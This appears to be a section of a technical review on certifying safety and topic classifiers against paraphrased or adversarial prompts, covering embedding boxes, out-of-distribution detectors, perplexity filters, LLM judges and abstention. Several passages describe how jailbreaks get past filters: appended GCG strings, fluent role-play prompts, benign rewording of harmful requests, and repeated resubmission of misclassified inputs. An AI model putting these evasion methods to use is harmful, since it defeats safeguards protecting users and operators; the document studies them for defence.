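### What a box contains besides its own sentences

A proof over a box is more useful than checking 17 sentences only if the box contains other real texts. In *ANTONIO*, an earlier paper on the tool that builds these boxes, Casadio et al. argued that a proof over a region with no unseen sentences gives no more assurance than measuring the classifier's accuracy.

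Casadio and colleagues call the coverage estimate described earlier "generalisability". It is the share of generated test sentences that fall inside the boxes. In the experiments with Vicuna, they counted only boxes with proofs, which contained up to 70.6 percent of the medical test sentences and 21.7 percent of the robot ones.

The test sentences were apparently the ones used to build the boxes. The medical test set has 15,530 sentences, exactly the number of variants that the three methods generated from the medical training questions, and the totals for robot questions match too. A sentence used to build an unfiltered box always lies in it. Proofs exist for 70.61 percent of the unfiltered medical boxes, so about that share of the sentences would be inside a box with a proof even if no box contained anything new. The measured share was 70.05 percent. For robot questions, 15.92 percent of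 boxes had proofs and 19.00 percent of sentences were inside them, so a few sentences fell into the boxes of other messages, probably because so many messages in that dataset ask the same thing.

In an earlier experiment, boxes built from word changes contained 47.67 percent of 144,500 variants of robot questions, but all of those variants had typos or word changes, and none were paraphrases.

A simple calculation suggests why a box may contain few new sentences. Suppose a box encloses n points, and someone draws one more point in the same way. For any one coordinate, the new point lies between the smallest and largest earlier values with probability (n − 1)/(n + 1). If the d coordinates varied independently, it would fall inside the whole box with probability:

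((n − 1) / (n + 1))ᵈ

For 17 points in 30 dimensions, the chance that a new sentence falls inside the region is about 3 percent if the coordinates are independent. Real coordinates are not independent, so the true chance could be much higher, but each added dimension is another in which the sentence can fall outside.

A follow-up paper, *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026), shows the same effect with far more points. The team built boxes from thousands of toxic prompts instead of variants of one message, using the internal representations of three guard classifiers they had trained, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. For GPT-2, a box around 9,900 prompts contained 83 percent of 100 new toxic prompts. For the much larger Llama model, it contained only 23 percent. The formula predicts 86 percent for GPT-2, which has 768 coordinates, and 44 percent for Llama, which has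 4,096.

### Whether a box depends less on its generator than a list does

A box can partly compensate for a generator that produces too narrow a range of paraphrases. If Vicuna never produces a particular rewording, the proof still covers that rewording as long as its embedding lies between those of the variants, whereas a finite list of paraphrases would miss it.

A bad paraphrase adds only one bad text to a list, but it can widen a box in every direction at once. If it doubles the width of a box in 10 of its 30 directions, the volume grows by a factor of 1,024, and the proof has to hold throughout the added space, whatever texts lie there. A box therefore depends on the generator somewhat less than a list does for coverage, but considerably more for validity.

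Kezins and colleagues ran into a related problem with mislabelled points. Their proofs are simple because they cover only the classifier's last step, which turns a weighted sum of the coordinates into a harm score. The lowest score in a box is always at the corner that takes the lower bound lⱼ where the weight for coordinate j is positive and the upper bound uⱼ where it is negative. Every configuration of boxes they tried contained a point that the classifier would let through.

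They also found that some of the toxic prompts used to build the boxes scored only 0.002 to 0.070, far below the thresholds for blocking. The classifiers missed these prompts, so the proof must fail for any box that contains one. The failed proofs therefore add little to the results of running the classifiers on the prompts, and they do not show whether the rest of each box is safe. Although the prompts came from a dataset instead of a paraphraser, the boxes still depended on generated text, because the dataset, ToxiGen, is machine-generated.

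Kezins and colleagues also tried replacing the box with a probability distribution fitted to the prompts. They could then calculate how much of the distribution scored above the threshold, which was 90 percent for GPT-2, 80 percent for Llama and 55 percent for BERT. One stray prompt affects a fitted distribution less than it affects the sides of a box. But the result is a probability under the fitted distribution, so how well it bounds the risk from real prompts depends on how well the distribution describes them.

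Neither method gives a guarantee for a message whose representation lies outside the modelled regions. Kezins and colleagues note that types of harm missing from their prompts, such as help with weapons or self-harm, get no region. Casadio and colleagues suggest running the classifier on every message as well as checking the boxes, so that it can still catch messages outside them. An attacker who adds a nonsense string to the painkiller question may well move its embedding out of every medical box, and the proof then doesn't cover the filter's answer.

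## Detecting unfamiliar input and declining to certify

If a designer can't make a generator reliable on every text, the system can instead abstain, giving no certified answer, whenever a check suggests that the generator has failed or is likely to. The check can examine either the received text or the paraphrases. For the query about peritonsillar abscess drainage, the system might abstain because the query is unlike any text used to test the generator, or because all five paraphrases left out the word "peritonsillar".

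### Distance from familiar text

Most input checks measure how far a text's embedding lies from the embeddings of familiar texts. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, developed such a check for models that summarise or translate. They averaged a model's internal vectors for the words of a text into one embedding, z. They then fitted a normal distribution, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, to the embeddings of training texts. Their version of the Mahalanobis distance is:

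MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

The matrix Σ⁻¹ rescales each direction by how much familiar texts vary along it. A displacement of 3 counts as (3/3)² = 1 in a direction where the standard deviation is 3, but as (3/0.5)² = 36 where it is 0.5. So a text scores highly if it is unusual in a direction where familiar texts vary little.

Some texts are unusual by any standard, and the relative Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

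RMD(z) = MD(z) − MD₀(z)

MD₀ is the distance from a second distribution, fitted to a broad sample of web text. If two articles are both 40 from BBC news, but one is 38 from web text and the other is 10, their relative distances are 2 and 30. The second article is ordinary web text that doesn't resemble BBC news. Subtracting MD₀ could let an attacker's nonsense string go undetected, though, if the string is about equally far from both distributions.

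Ren and colleagues tested these scores on a summariser trained on BBC news and a translator from English to French. They scored both the input and the output, comparing the output with human-written summaries or translations. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar text gets a higher score than a random familiar one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

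| Score | Summariser, CNN and Daily Mail news | Summariser, chat dialogues | Translator, legal text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the output | 0.424 | 0.851 | 0.392 |
| Mahalanobis distance, input | 0.651 | 0.995 | 0.511 |
| Relative distance, input | 0.828 | 0.999 | 0.389 |
| Mahalanobis distance, output | 0.944 | 0.985 | 0.482 |
| Relative distance, output | 0.958 | 0.998 | 0.355 |
| Classifier trained to tell familiar text from web text, output | 0.989 | 0.997 | 0.507 |

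Perplexity measures how improbable a model's output is according to the model itself, and it did worse than guessing at detecting CNN and Daily Mail articles as unfamiliar. A common failure was to summarise a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted". The model probably assigned this stock sentence a high probability, so perplexity was low even though the summary had failed completely. A paraphraser that copies its input could have low perplexity for a similar reason.

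No score worked on legal text. Ren and colleagues suggest the reason is vocabulary, since 48.8 percent of the distinct words in the legal test set also appeared in the training data, the highest share for any test set. The failure did little harm because the translator handled legal text well. A paraphraser could do worse, even on text whose words are all familiar, because swapping "must" for "may" changes a legal duty.

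The distances are also a weak guide to output quality for individual texts. People rated summaries of 400 texts from four sources, and across all four the relative distance of the output had a rank correlation of 0.385 with quality, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Among the BBC articles alone, the correlation was 0.053. The score can therefore help identify risky kinds of text, but it can't pick out the familiar text on which the generator will fail, such as a radiology sentence that resembles thousands of others but loses its "may" when paraphrased.

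### Newer detectors and their blind spots

Averaging a text's word vectors discards information. A two-word text with the vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1) has the same average, (0, 0), as one with (−1, 1) and (1, −1). *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the plain average with a learned one that gives some words more weight than others. This should matter for certificates, because changing one dose or negation barely moves the plain average of a long message.

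They set each detector's threshold to accept 95 percent of familiar texts and counted how many unfamiliar ones it also accepted. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, the Mahalanobis distance accepted 92 percent and the new detector 13 percent. Ren and colleagues' classifier was already close to perfect on this task, so the gain is smaller than it looks, but the new detector works without the sample of web text that their classifier needed for contrast. On the translation task, the new detector still accepted 89 percent of legal sentences and 62 percent of medical ones.

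A detector can rank texts backwards. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, used the internal states of small language models to measure how far texts were from ordinary messages. On a collection of hateful and ordinary tweets, the AUROC was 0.444, so the hateful tweets tended to look more normal than the ordinary ones. A classifier trained with labels on the same features reached 0.644, so the features contained useful information.

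This happens because a group's average squared distance from the reference is the squared distance from the reference to the group's centre plus the group's spread around that centre. If ordinary messages have a centre at 0 and a spread of 1, their average is 1. A group with its centre at 0.5 and a spread of 0.5 averages only 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75, although its centre is farther away. Hateful tweets were similarly off-centre but tightly clustered. Not every task shows this reversal, and the same score worked well on spam and fairly well on jailbreaks.

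Saghir also found that some detectors mostly measure length. One had an AUROC of 0.919 on spam, but only 0.530 when the spam and ordinary messages were of similar length. A designer who tests a detector on long technical reports and short everyday questions could similarly mistake a length detector for one that recognizes unfamiliar text.

For general-purpose paraphrasers, it isn't clear what the reference texts should be. Hofmann and colleagues say it is hard to define what is familiar to a large language model because its training data is secret and very broad, and because it is trained in several stages. A designer could avoid this problem by using texts for which people have already checked the generator's paraphrases. The distance would then measure how far a message is from text on which the generator has been checked, but it would still miss failures that depend on one word.

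### Perplexity filters

A simpler input check asks how improbable the received text is. Jain and colleagues, who tested the paraphrase defence, also tested a filter that computes:

−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The filter computes the average negative log-probability that a language model gives each token in a prompt, based on the tokens before it. It flags the prompt if this average exceeds a threshold, set at the highest value among a collection of plain harmful requests. A second version averages over windows of ten tokens, so that a long ordinary passage can't dilute a short nonsense string.

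Both versions caught nearly all the strings from the automated GCG attack. Across five models, the first version flagged an average of 6 percent of harmless instructions and the second 9 percent. When Vicuna supplied the probabilities, the figures were 11 and 15 percent. Jain and colleagues call losing one harmless query in ten untenable and suggest sending flagged prompts to another defence. Withholding only the certificate would be milder, because the user could still get an answer.

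The false alarms are more common on some topics than others. Shi and colleagues warn that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, so one threshold may not suit every topic. The abscess query, with its surgical term and missing verb, could easily be flagged too. In their tests on Gemini, the filter worked extremely well against Beam Search's random-looking tokens but poorly against Actor Critic's readable text.

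### Exact rules for paraphrases

Checks on the output can catch failures on text that looks familiar. The most reliable checks are exact rules that a program can apply. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash reword school mathematics questions in 11 languages. Their program accepted a paraphrase only if it contained the same numbers as the original, each as many times, and otherwise ran the prompt again.

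They then had Gemini solve the original and reworded questions. For English, its two answers matched 94 to 97 percent of the time, depending on the question set. Across all languages, the range was 87 to 100 percent. Some mismatches may be Gemini's mistakes in solving the problem, so these figures only roughly indicate how many questions changed in meaning.

For the dosage instruction, the rule would reject a paraphrase that says "25 mg", but it would also reject the correct "2,500 micrograms". It would accept the incorrect "2.5 g", a version without the "not", and, in a message about two drugs, paraphrases that swapped their doses. A designer could add rules for units and negations, but each new rule is likely to exclude some valid rewordings too.

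An exact copy passes every rule of this kind. If a system replaces the paraphrases that fail, it may end up with mostly near copies, even when the generator's first attempts were varied. A second check should therefore require a minimum number of paraphrases that differ substantially from the input and from one another. The system would then always abstain on a password, but it would lose only a trivial certificate.

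### Language models as judges

Rules can't determine whether a whole sentence has kept its meaning, so many researchers use a language model to judge. Pinneri and Louizos used Qwen 1.5 4B, which also generated their paraphrases. To validate it, they tested it on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5, and counted a rating of 4 or more as equivalent.

The judge accepted 301 pairs, of which 193 were equivalent, a precision of 64 percent. It missed 145 equivalent pairs. Only 8 of the 108 wrongly accepted pairs had a rating below 2.5, so most were fairly similar but not equivalent, the kind of pair that drift produces. Precision would probably be higher on a paraphraser's output, where a larger share of the candidates are valid.

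Accepting only verdicts in which the judge was at least 98 percent confident raised precision to 92 percent. But the judge then accepted just 24 pairs and found only 6.5 percent of the equivalent ones. At that rate, a system would need about 77 valid candidates to yield five accepted paraphrases. The accepted paraphrases might also be the ones that change the original least, since those are the easiest to approve with confidence.

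That judge is small and old. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) tested four newer ones on 80 passages, each on a different topic. He changed one short phrase in each so that the passage made a different claim. Forty changes affected how possible or necessary something was, 29 affected frequency or quantity, and 11 affected precision. One of them changed a mineral's water content from "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly" 1.5 percent.

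Each judge saw the changed passage in three conditions. In the first, the rest of the passage stayed the same. In the second, Gemma 4 31B reworded the rest of the passage but kept the changed sentence word for word. The third used the same rewrite but gave the judge a checklist covering every factual claim, qualification, negation, statement of possibility or frequency, scope and causal claim. The table shows how often each judge wrongly approved the changed passage as having the same meaning.

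| Judge | Change alone | Change in a reworded passage | Reworded passage, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |

On passages with a usable verdict in both conditions, rewording raised DeepSeek's false approval rate by 60.0 percentage points, Gemma's by 35.1, Qwen's by 34.2 and GLM's by 23.3. The checklist lowered these rates by 76.0, 54.5, 34.2 and 24.0 points respectively. No judge rejected a reworded passage after approving the bare change. Of the 960 planned verdicts, 36 were missing. Only three of the eight comparisons met the study's standards for completeness and controls. The missing verdicts could not have changed the direction of any result.

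Some judges mentioned the change but still approved it. DeepSeek rejected changing "We often mistake familiarity for understanding" to "We always mistake familiarity for understanding" when that was the only edit. When the same change appeared in a reworded passage, DeepSeek mentioned a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift" but approved the passage. With the checklist, it rejected the same passage.

A paraphraser rewords the whole text, so the second condition is closest to what a certification system would face. A designer who tested GLM or Qwen only on small edits would think the model nearly perfect. Of the 24 rewrites that Kaliutau had reviewed, 20 contained a possible second change of meaning. A second change is another reason to reject a passage, so it doesn't excuse the false approvals.

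The study can't show how many good paraphrases the checklist would reject, because the only valid candidate in each test was the original passage with a heading added, which is nearly a copy. The judges accepted 909 of these 924 candidates, but GLM with the checklist rejected 8 of 77. A judge that accepted near copies and rejected every real paraphrase could have scored perfectly. The checklist adds little overhead and is clearly worth using against drift, but it needs testing on varied, valid rewordings before it is used for certification.

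### The cost of abstaining

Abstentions lower certified accuracy because a text without a certificate counts as a failure. In the earlier invented example, 62 percent of everyday messages got a certificate. So did 82 percent of technical messages, mostly because the generator had copied them. If a tenth of all messages are technical, the overall certified rate is 64 percent. A detector that flags every technical message and 5 percent of everyday ones lowers that rate to 53 percent. Because the detector lowers the score even though it stops the system from issuing misleading certificates for technical messages, researchers who compete on certified accuracy have little reason to add it.

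Everyday users in this example still get a certificate 59 percent of the time, while technical users never get one. Other kinds of classifier show similar imbalances. Jones and colleagues found in 2021 that abstaining on uncertain cases can widen accuracy gaps between groups, a result that *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) takes as its starting point. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains that uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups, and that abstaining can even reduce accuracy for the groups where it is already lowest.

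Setting a separate threshold for each group does not solve this. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) keeps every group's error rate below one limit, but according to its ethics statement, a group with a structurally high error rate will always get fewer answers. The paper recommends monitoring how often each group gets an answer as well as how often the answers are wrong.

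Dialect speakers could lose certificates because the detector flags their messages as unfamiliar, or because a fluency filter discards valid paraphrases in the dialect, as Chataigner and colleagues suspected theirs did. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) found that gaps between dialects arise at every stage of building and using a language model, and that individual fixes reduce particular gaps without closing the underlying one. Retraining the detector on more dialect would therefore probably help only in part. Nobody has measured how often systems that certify over paraphrases abstain on dialect input.

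The effect of an abstention depends on what happens next. If the chatbot uses the classifier's ordinary label, the user notices nothing but has no guarantee. If a pharmacist reviews the message, a specialist's question takes longer to answer than a routine one, and an attacker could flood the pharmacist with odd messages. If the chatbot refuses every uncertified message, surgeons and dialect speakers would find it much less useful than other people would.

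### The detector as a target

If a detector determines which messages can get a certificate, an attacker has a reason to fool it. Jain and colleagues cite theoretical results implying that a strong detector of adversarial inputs should be as hard to build as a robust classifier. If so, adding a detector moves the problem to a different model without making it easier.

They also attacked their own perplexity filter by making the string search favour probable text. At the strongest preference that still left a working attack, nearly all the strings passed the whole-prompt filter, but only 20 percent passed the windowed filter. Shortening the string from 20 tokens to 10 raised the attack's average success rate from 32 to 52 percent and the share of strings that passed a ten-token window from 17 to 32 percent. These searches were weak by later standards, so the filter may have looked stronger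 than it was, and an attacker who writes ordinary text may not need to search at all.

A detector that occasionally misses nonsense can still be useful as a defence. When a certificate depends on the detector, though, the generator may copy a text that the detector misses, and the attack is then certified. Ruling this out would require a proof that the detector flags every text in the threat model on which the generator fails. Neither a Mahalanobis distance nor a language-model judge comes with such a proof.

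An attacker can also try to make the system abstain. Suppose the system has certified the painkiller question, so the classifier labels every text in S(x) medical. The detector may still flag one of those texts, and the system will then abstain instead of answering "medical". The certificate doesn't rule this out, because it covers only the classifier's label. Abstaining is harmless if flagged messages go to a person, but the attacker may benefit if the chatbot answers them as usual.

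### Falling back on hand-specified edits

When the checks reject a generator's paraphrases, the system could still issue a certificate over edits that a person has defined in advance. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023) uses a simple definition. For a text x of L words and a permitted share d, the model f must return the correct answer y whenever:

‖x' − x‖₀ ≤ dL

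The left-hand side counts the positions where x' has a different word. If a message has 20 words and d is 0.1, an attacker may replace any two words with any others. This set doesn't depend on a paraphraser, so an attacker can't shrink it by choosing text that the paraphraser copies.

But it is a poor substitute for a set of paraphrases. It leaves out "ok to drink on these pain pills?", which is a valid rewording of the painkiller question, and includes changes that reverse the meaning. Replacing "2.5" with "25" in the dosage instruction takes one edit, so a classifier that correctly labels the overdose unsafe can't have a certificate for even one replaced word. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that no certificate of this type can extend past the point where the meaning changes. They also state that their certificate, which counts substitutions, does not cover an added string of arbitrary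 length.

*Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing* (ICML 2026) partly addresses both points. It notes that earlier certificates treat all token changes as equally severe. Its certificate limits both how many tokens change and how far their embeddings move. To obtain this certificate, the system repeatedly selects a random subset of the tokens and adds normally distributed noise to their embeddings. Such noise has no clear meaning for the tokens themselves because, as *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out, a vocabulary is a list of separate items.

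The method first pads the prompt with dummy tokens, so that adding a string at the end counts as replacing the padding. The certificate can then cover any string that fits. With 20 dummy tokens, it could cover the 20-token strings that Jain and colleagues tested, but not a 200-token story. A certificate that covers added strings is more relevant to the painkiller attack than one that covers only paraphrases without the string.

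The limit on embedding movement allows finer distinctions than a count of tokens does, but it is harder to interpret because a short movement doesn't guarantee a small change of meaning. Word embeddings can place "good" close to "bad", for example. The limit also doesn't cover rewordings that change the order or number of words throughout a message. A system with this fallback should report its two kinds of certificate separately, because a combined certified rate would mix guarantees about small edits with guarantees about paraphrases.

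The fallback also shouldn't change the answer a message gets. Smoothing certifies a majority vote over noisy copies, while checking a list of paraphrases usually certifies the classifier itself, and the two can disagree. If the detector chose between them, an attacker could change the system's answer by fooling the detector, without violating either certificate. A safer design would use the smoothed vote for every message and also run it on the paraphrases that pass the checks. Each paraphrase would need its own noisy copies, so checking a message and five paraphrases would take about six times as much computation as checking the message alone.

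## Whether attackers must use text the generator handles badly

A sceptic about these certificates can put the objection as an argument:

1. A certificate covers only what the generator g produces from the input.
2. What g produces matches the real paraphrases of a text only if the text is familiar.
3. Attackers choose unfamiliar text.
4. Therefore, a certificate is weakest on the inputs where people most need one.

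Premise 1 is true of any certificate over a list of paraphrases. A box of embeddings covers some texts that g never generated, but g's outputs still determine where the box lies. Premise 2 is roughly right about older paraphrasers, but current language models also fail on some familiar text. It would be more accurate to say that g's outputs match the real paraphrases much better for some texts than for others. Premise 3 then becomes the claim that attackers choose text that g handles badly, which depends on the attacker.

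### Attacks that have no original text

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) classifies attackers by whether they can choose their starting input and by what the finished input has to preserve. Most of the defence papers it surveys assume that the attacker receives a random test input and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make changes nobody could notice, and found no compelling example. Email spammers can write anything that delivers the advertisement, so a spam message needn't be an altered version of an earlier email.

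Someone who wants medical advice from the chatbot is in much the same position as a spammer, because any message that gets past the filter and draws out the advice will do. If x is "Is it safe to take these painkillers with a glass of wine?", a certificate at x covers rewordings of that question, but the attacker can ask a different one.

### Strange strings

Premise 3 applies to an attacker who adds a string of nonsense, because a generator may drop the string, copy it or turn it into an instruction.

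Few attackers have to use text the generator handles badly. Jain and colleagues allowed the GCG search 513,000 model evaluations, and they estimated that such attacks take 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacks on image classifiers. Their perplexity filter then caught nearly all the strings. An attacker who can get the same result with ordinary sentences has little reason to search for a string that a simple filter can detect.

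### Fluent prose

Pratap and colleagues tested fluent jailbreaks, which contain no short run of words whose removal would stop them from working. A perplexity filter flagged none of them in 3,000 test records. The audit also covered Erase-and-Check, a defence with a certificate. Erase-and-Check deletes tokens one at a time from the end of a prompt, up to a fixed limit, and blocks the prompt if a safety filter flags any of the shortened versions. If an attacker has appended a string no longer than that limit, one of the shortened versions is the plain harmful request. A role-play jailbreak has no such string, so the certificate doesn't apply to it.

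Ordinary rewording can be enough to get a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had Grok-3 write 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful questions, with no attempt to make them effective as attacks. They then estimated how often several small chatbots would answer each version harmfully. To measure very low rates, they altered a chatbot's internal activations so that harmful answers became more common, sampled k answers from the altered model, and computed:

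(1/k) Σ h(aᵢ) · p(aᵢ) / q(aᵢ)

Here h(aᵢ) is 1 if answer aᵢ is harmful and 0 otherwise, p is the answer's probability under the original model, and q is its probability under the altered one. The ratio corrects for the alteration. The table gives their estimates for a question about spreading xenophobia.

| Chatbot | Harmful answers to the original question | Harmful answers to the riskiest of 25 rewordings |
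|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | About 1 in 1.1 million | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | About 1 in 7.7 million | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 in 5,000 | 45% |

These are the riskiest rewordings, so they exaggerate the effect of a typical one, and the smallest probabilities are rough. The study also measured chatbots' answers, not a classifier's labels. But the riskiest rewordings produced harmful answers sooner when the researchers sampled from the unaltered models. All the rewordings came from an ordinary paraphraser, so an attacker can succeed with the kind of text that g handles well.

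The problem in this case is missing coverage. Suppose one in 25 of g's outputs for a question would get past a filter that catches the rest. Five paraphrases drawn at random would all miss the dangerous wording 82 percent of the time, and the question would get a certificate. With 75 paraphrases, that falls to 5 percent. The generator is working correctly, and the designer only has to draw more paraphrases from it.

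More samples don't help with wordings that g never produces. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people to attack a chatbot behind a prototype set of safety classifiers, with rewards of up to $15,000. One of the two main successful strategies in the most severe reports was "benign paraphrasing", or rewording a harmful request so that it looks innocent. The reworded request may not be a paraphrase in the ordinary sense. Someone who can't get an answer about painkillers and wine might ask what a bartender should know about customers who take painkillers. The answer could be just as useful, but the two questions don't mean the same thing, so a set containing every paraphrase of the first would still leave out the second.

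A detector of unusual text doesn't help here, because the bartender question isn't unusual. The remedy is a wider set that includes paraphrases from several generators, rewordings collected from people, and different questions that seek the same answer. Sharma and colleagues similarly widened their classifiers' training data with paraphrases, translations and known jailbreaking techniques. With an improved version of the classifiers, the system refused more than 95 percent of jailbreak attempts kept out of training, compared with 14 percent without classifiers. This result doesn't certify robustness, and paraphrases were only one part of the training, but it suggests that widening the data is practical.

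### Rare but natural text

An attacker who can choose the starting text can also look for one that the classifier already gets wrong, and so may not need to change anything. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, points out that the usual robustness score is "not truly worst case", because it takes the worst change to each test input but the test inputs are a random sample.

If a classifier misclassifies a share r of natural inputs, an attacker who tries them at random needs 1/r attempts on average to find an error and can then resubmit the same input. With r = 0.02, that is 50 attempts. Over 10,000 submissions, the attacker would cause an error 99.51 percent of the time. To keep that figure to 5 percent, the classifier would need an error rate of about 1 in 10,000. Goodfellow applies the criticism to certified defences too, since they also leave the classifier's decisions fixed. Abstaining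 on doubtful inputs lowers r but doesn't help in the long run unless r reaches zero.

A certificate may help this attacker. Goodfellow's simplest defence is to remember every input and abstain when one is repeated, and he expects attackers to respond by varying the input slightly. Suppose the medical filter wrongly labels a certified question in hospital shorthand as non-medical. The certificate guarantees that every paraphrase in S(x) gets the same wrong label, so the attacker has a supply of variations that are certain to work.

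Classifiers and generators probably make more mistakes on rare text, because they learn mostly from common text. But this attacker only needs the classifier to make a mistake, so a familiar question that the classifier misses would work equally well.

Premise 3 is therefore true of attackers who add strange strings, but not of attackers in general. The sceptic can do without it, because an attacker needs only a text that no certificate covers, or one whose certificate guarantees the wrong label. Both kinds of text can exist even if g works equally well everywhere. This weaker argument still shows that a certificate offers limited protection against attack, but not that unfamiliar text is the main reason, so a designer who improved g only on unfamiliar text would leave most of the problem in place.

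### Why a low failure rate doesn't stop a search

Suppose a tester draws 1,000 prompts at random from a distribution D and sees no failures. The failure rate on D is then below 0.3 percent, at one-sided 95 percent confidence. If a user sends ten messages that also come from D, the chance of at least one failure is under 3 percent.

Suppose that one message in 1,000 under D is in hospital shorthand, and that the filter fails on all of those and nothing else. The true failure rate is 0.1 percent, well within the limit, but an attacker who writes in shorthand succeeds every time. In 37 percent of samples of this size, the tester would see no shorthand and would report no failures.

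A weaker limit still holds when the attacker's selection is mild. If the attacker sends each message with at most K times its probability under D, the attacker's success rate is at most K times the failure rate under D. For K = 10, the limit rises from 0.3 to 3 percent. Once K passes about 334, the limit exceeds 100 percent and guarantees nothing. If an attacker always sends the same message, which might have a probability of one in a billion under D, K would have to be at least one billion.

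Attackers also benefit from making many queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each of many queries was to produce a harmful output, and found that the probability for the riskiest query rises predictably with the number of queries. If p is that probability, −log p shrinks by a roughly constant factor for each tenfold increase in queries. In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 queries works with a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest of 1,000 with a probability of 10⁻⁴, so −log₁₀ p shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. At the same rate, the riskiest of 10,000 would work about 0.2 percent of the time, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7 percent. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. They assume that later queries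 come from the same distribution as the test queries, and acknowledge that real attackers may adapt.

### Certificates over a declared distribution

Chaudhary and colleagues designed Lumos, a programming language for statistical certificates of this kind. The tester writes a program that defines a distribution of prompts. The program holds a graph of concepts or questions, picks a random part of it, and inserts that part into a template to make a prompt. It can also call an outside tool to reword the prompt. Lumos checks that the tool returns text but can't check that the meaning is the same, so a faulty paraphraser would change the distribution without warning. Lumos then computes a confidence interval from the results.

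Chaudhary and colleagues consider isolated failures inevitable in such a large space of inputs, so they don't claim to rule out attacks. They argue that statistical certificates are therefore the "strongest attainable guarantees" for deployed systems. This is plausible for large proprietary models, but even the strongest guarantee may be too weak for some purposes.

The accuracy they measured depends heavily on the declared distribution. They asked Qwen2-VL, a model that reads images, whether a right turn was possible in simulated street scenes where the road was clear. It answered correctly 83.2 percent of the time in clear weather (certified interval 78 to 88 percent) and 6.0 percent in heavy rain (3 to 10 percent). If the tester had declared one distribution with nine clear-weather scenes for every rainy one, accuracy would have been about 75 percent, and the tester could not have told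 from that figure that rain was the problem.

A tester can instead specify a distribution of attacks. Chaudhary and colleagues inserted extra instructions at random into known jailbreaks and used them to ask for private email addresses. They certified that the 4-billion-parameter Qwen-3 had at least a 24 percent chance of revealing private information, averaged over ten such tests. Their method for checking each prompt comes from *BEAVER* (2025), which certifies that, for each of five models, at least 42 percent of the prompts in its own adversarial privacy distribution are risky.

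Letting attackers choose their prompts doesn't weaken these findings, because they can always draw prompts at random and do at least this well. A low failure rate gives no such assurance, since a new kind of jailbreak would fall outside the declared distribution. Plain sampling also provides little information about how dangerous a well-behaved model is. According to *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), it usually gives a lower limit of zero on the probability of harm, because harmful outputs are so rare. A thousand clean samples could come from a model that never fails or from one that fails once in 1,000 prompts.

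### Limited budgets and access

One reply to the sceptic is that attackers can't search forever. Jain and colleagues propose limiting the attacker's computation instead of the size of the change, since nobody reads a chatbot's inputs to check that they look normal. They also propose assuming that attackers can't see a defence's parameters.

Under this kind of threat model, a certificate offers some protection. If at most 1 percent of g's paraphrases get past the filter, an attacker who uses g to reword a question needs at least 100 attempts on average. A proof that covers every output of g makes that method useless. The certificate therefore protects against the easiest attack, which is to ask g for another version, but it guarantees no minimum effort for an attacker who uses a different generator or writes the text by hand.

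How much a budget restricts an attacker depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. Goodfellow contrasts someone trying to fool face recognition at a guarded entrance, who may be arrested after one failure, with someone who uploads fake images from anonymous accounts until one passes a detector. Chatbot users are usually closer to the uploader. If the filter misses 0.3 percent of messages and each account can send 20 a day, a random search takes on average about 17 days with one account and less than two with ten. Anyone with a copy of the filter can search offline without a limit.

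Hard goals stop many attackers. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody in Sharma and colleagues' test got answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives, though some people did extract harmful information. But the person asking about painkillers needs only one answer. For the follow-up, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), attackers also reported how long each attempt took to develop. Records like these measure an attacker's effort more directly than a paraphrase certificate does, although they can't rule out a quicker attack that nobody thought of.

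### Flagging unusual text

A system can also flag unusual inputs and refuse to certify them. This works well against nonsense strings, so it is a good reply to the sceptic's original premise 3. It does not stop fluent attacks, as the 3,000 records without a detection show. It can stop attacks that use rare natural text, but only by denying certificates to honest specialists who write that way too. Flagging unusual inputs also gives attackers a reason to write ordinary prose, and the system's protection then depends on how many ordinary rewordings the certificate covers.

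### Accidental rewording

The best reply is that a certificate need not be about attacks. Gilmer and colleagues urge researchers to say whether they are studying small changes for the sake of security, and accept that there are other good reasons. A pharmacy, for example, might want its classifier to give the same answer however a colleague phrases an instruction. Nobody is searching for failures in that case, so an average failure rate is the right thing to measure.

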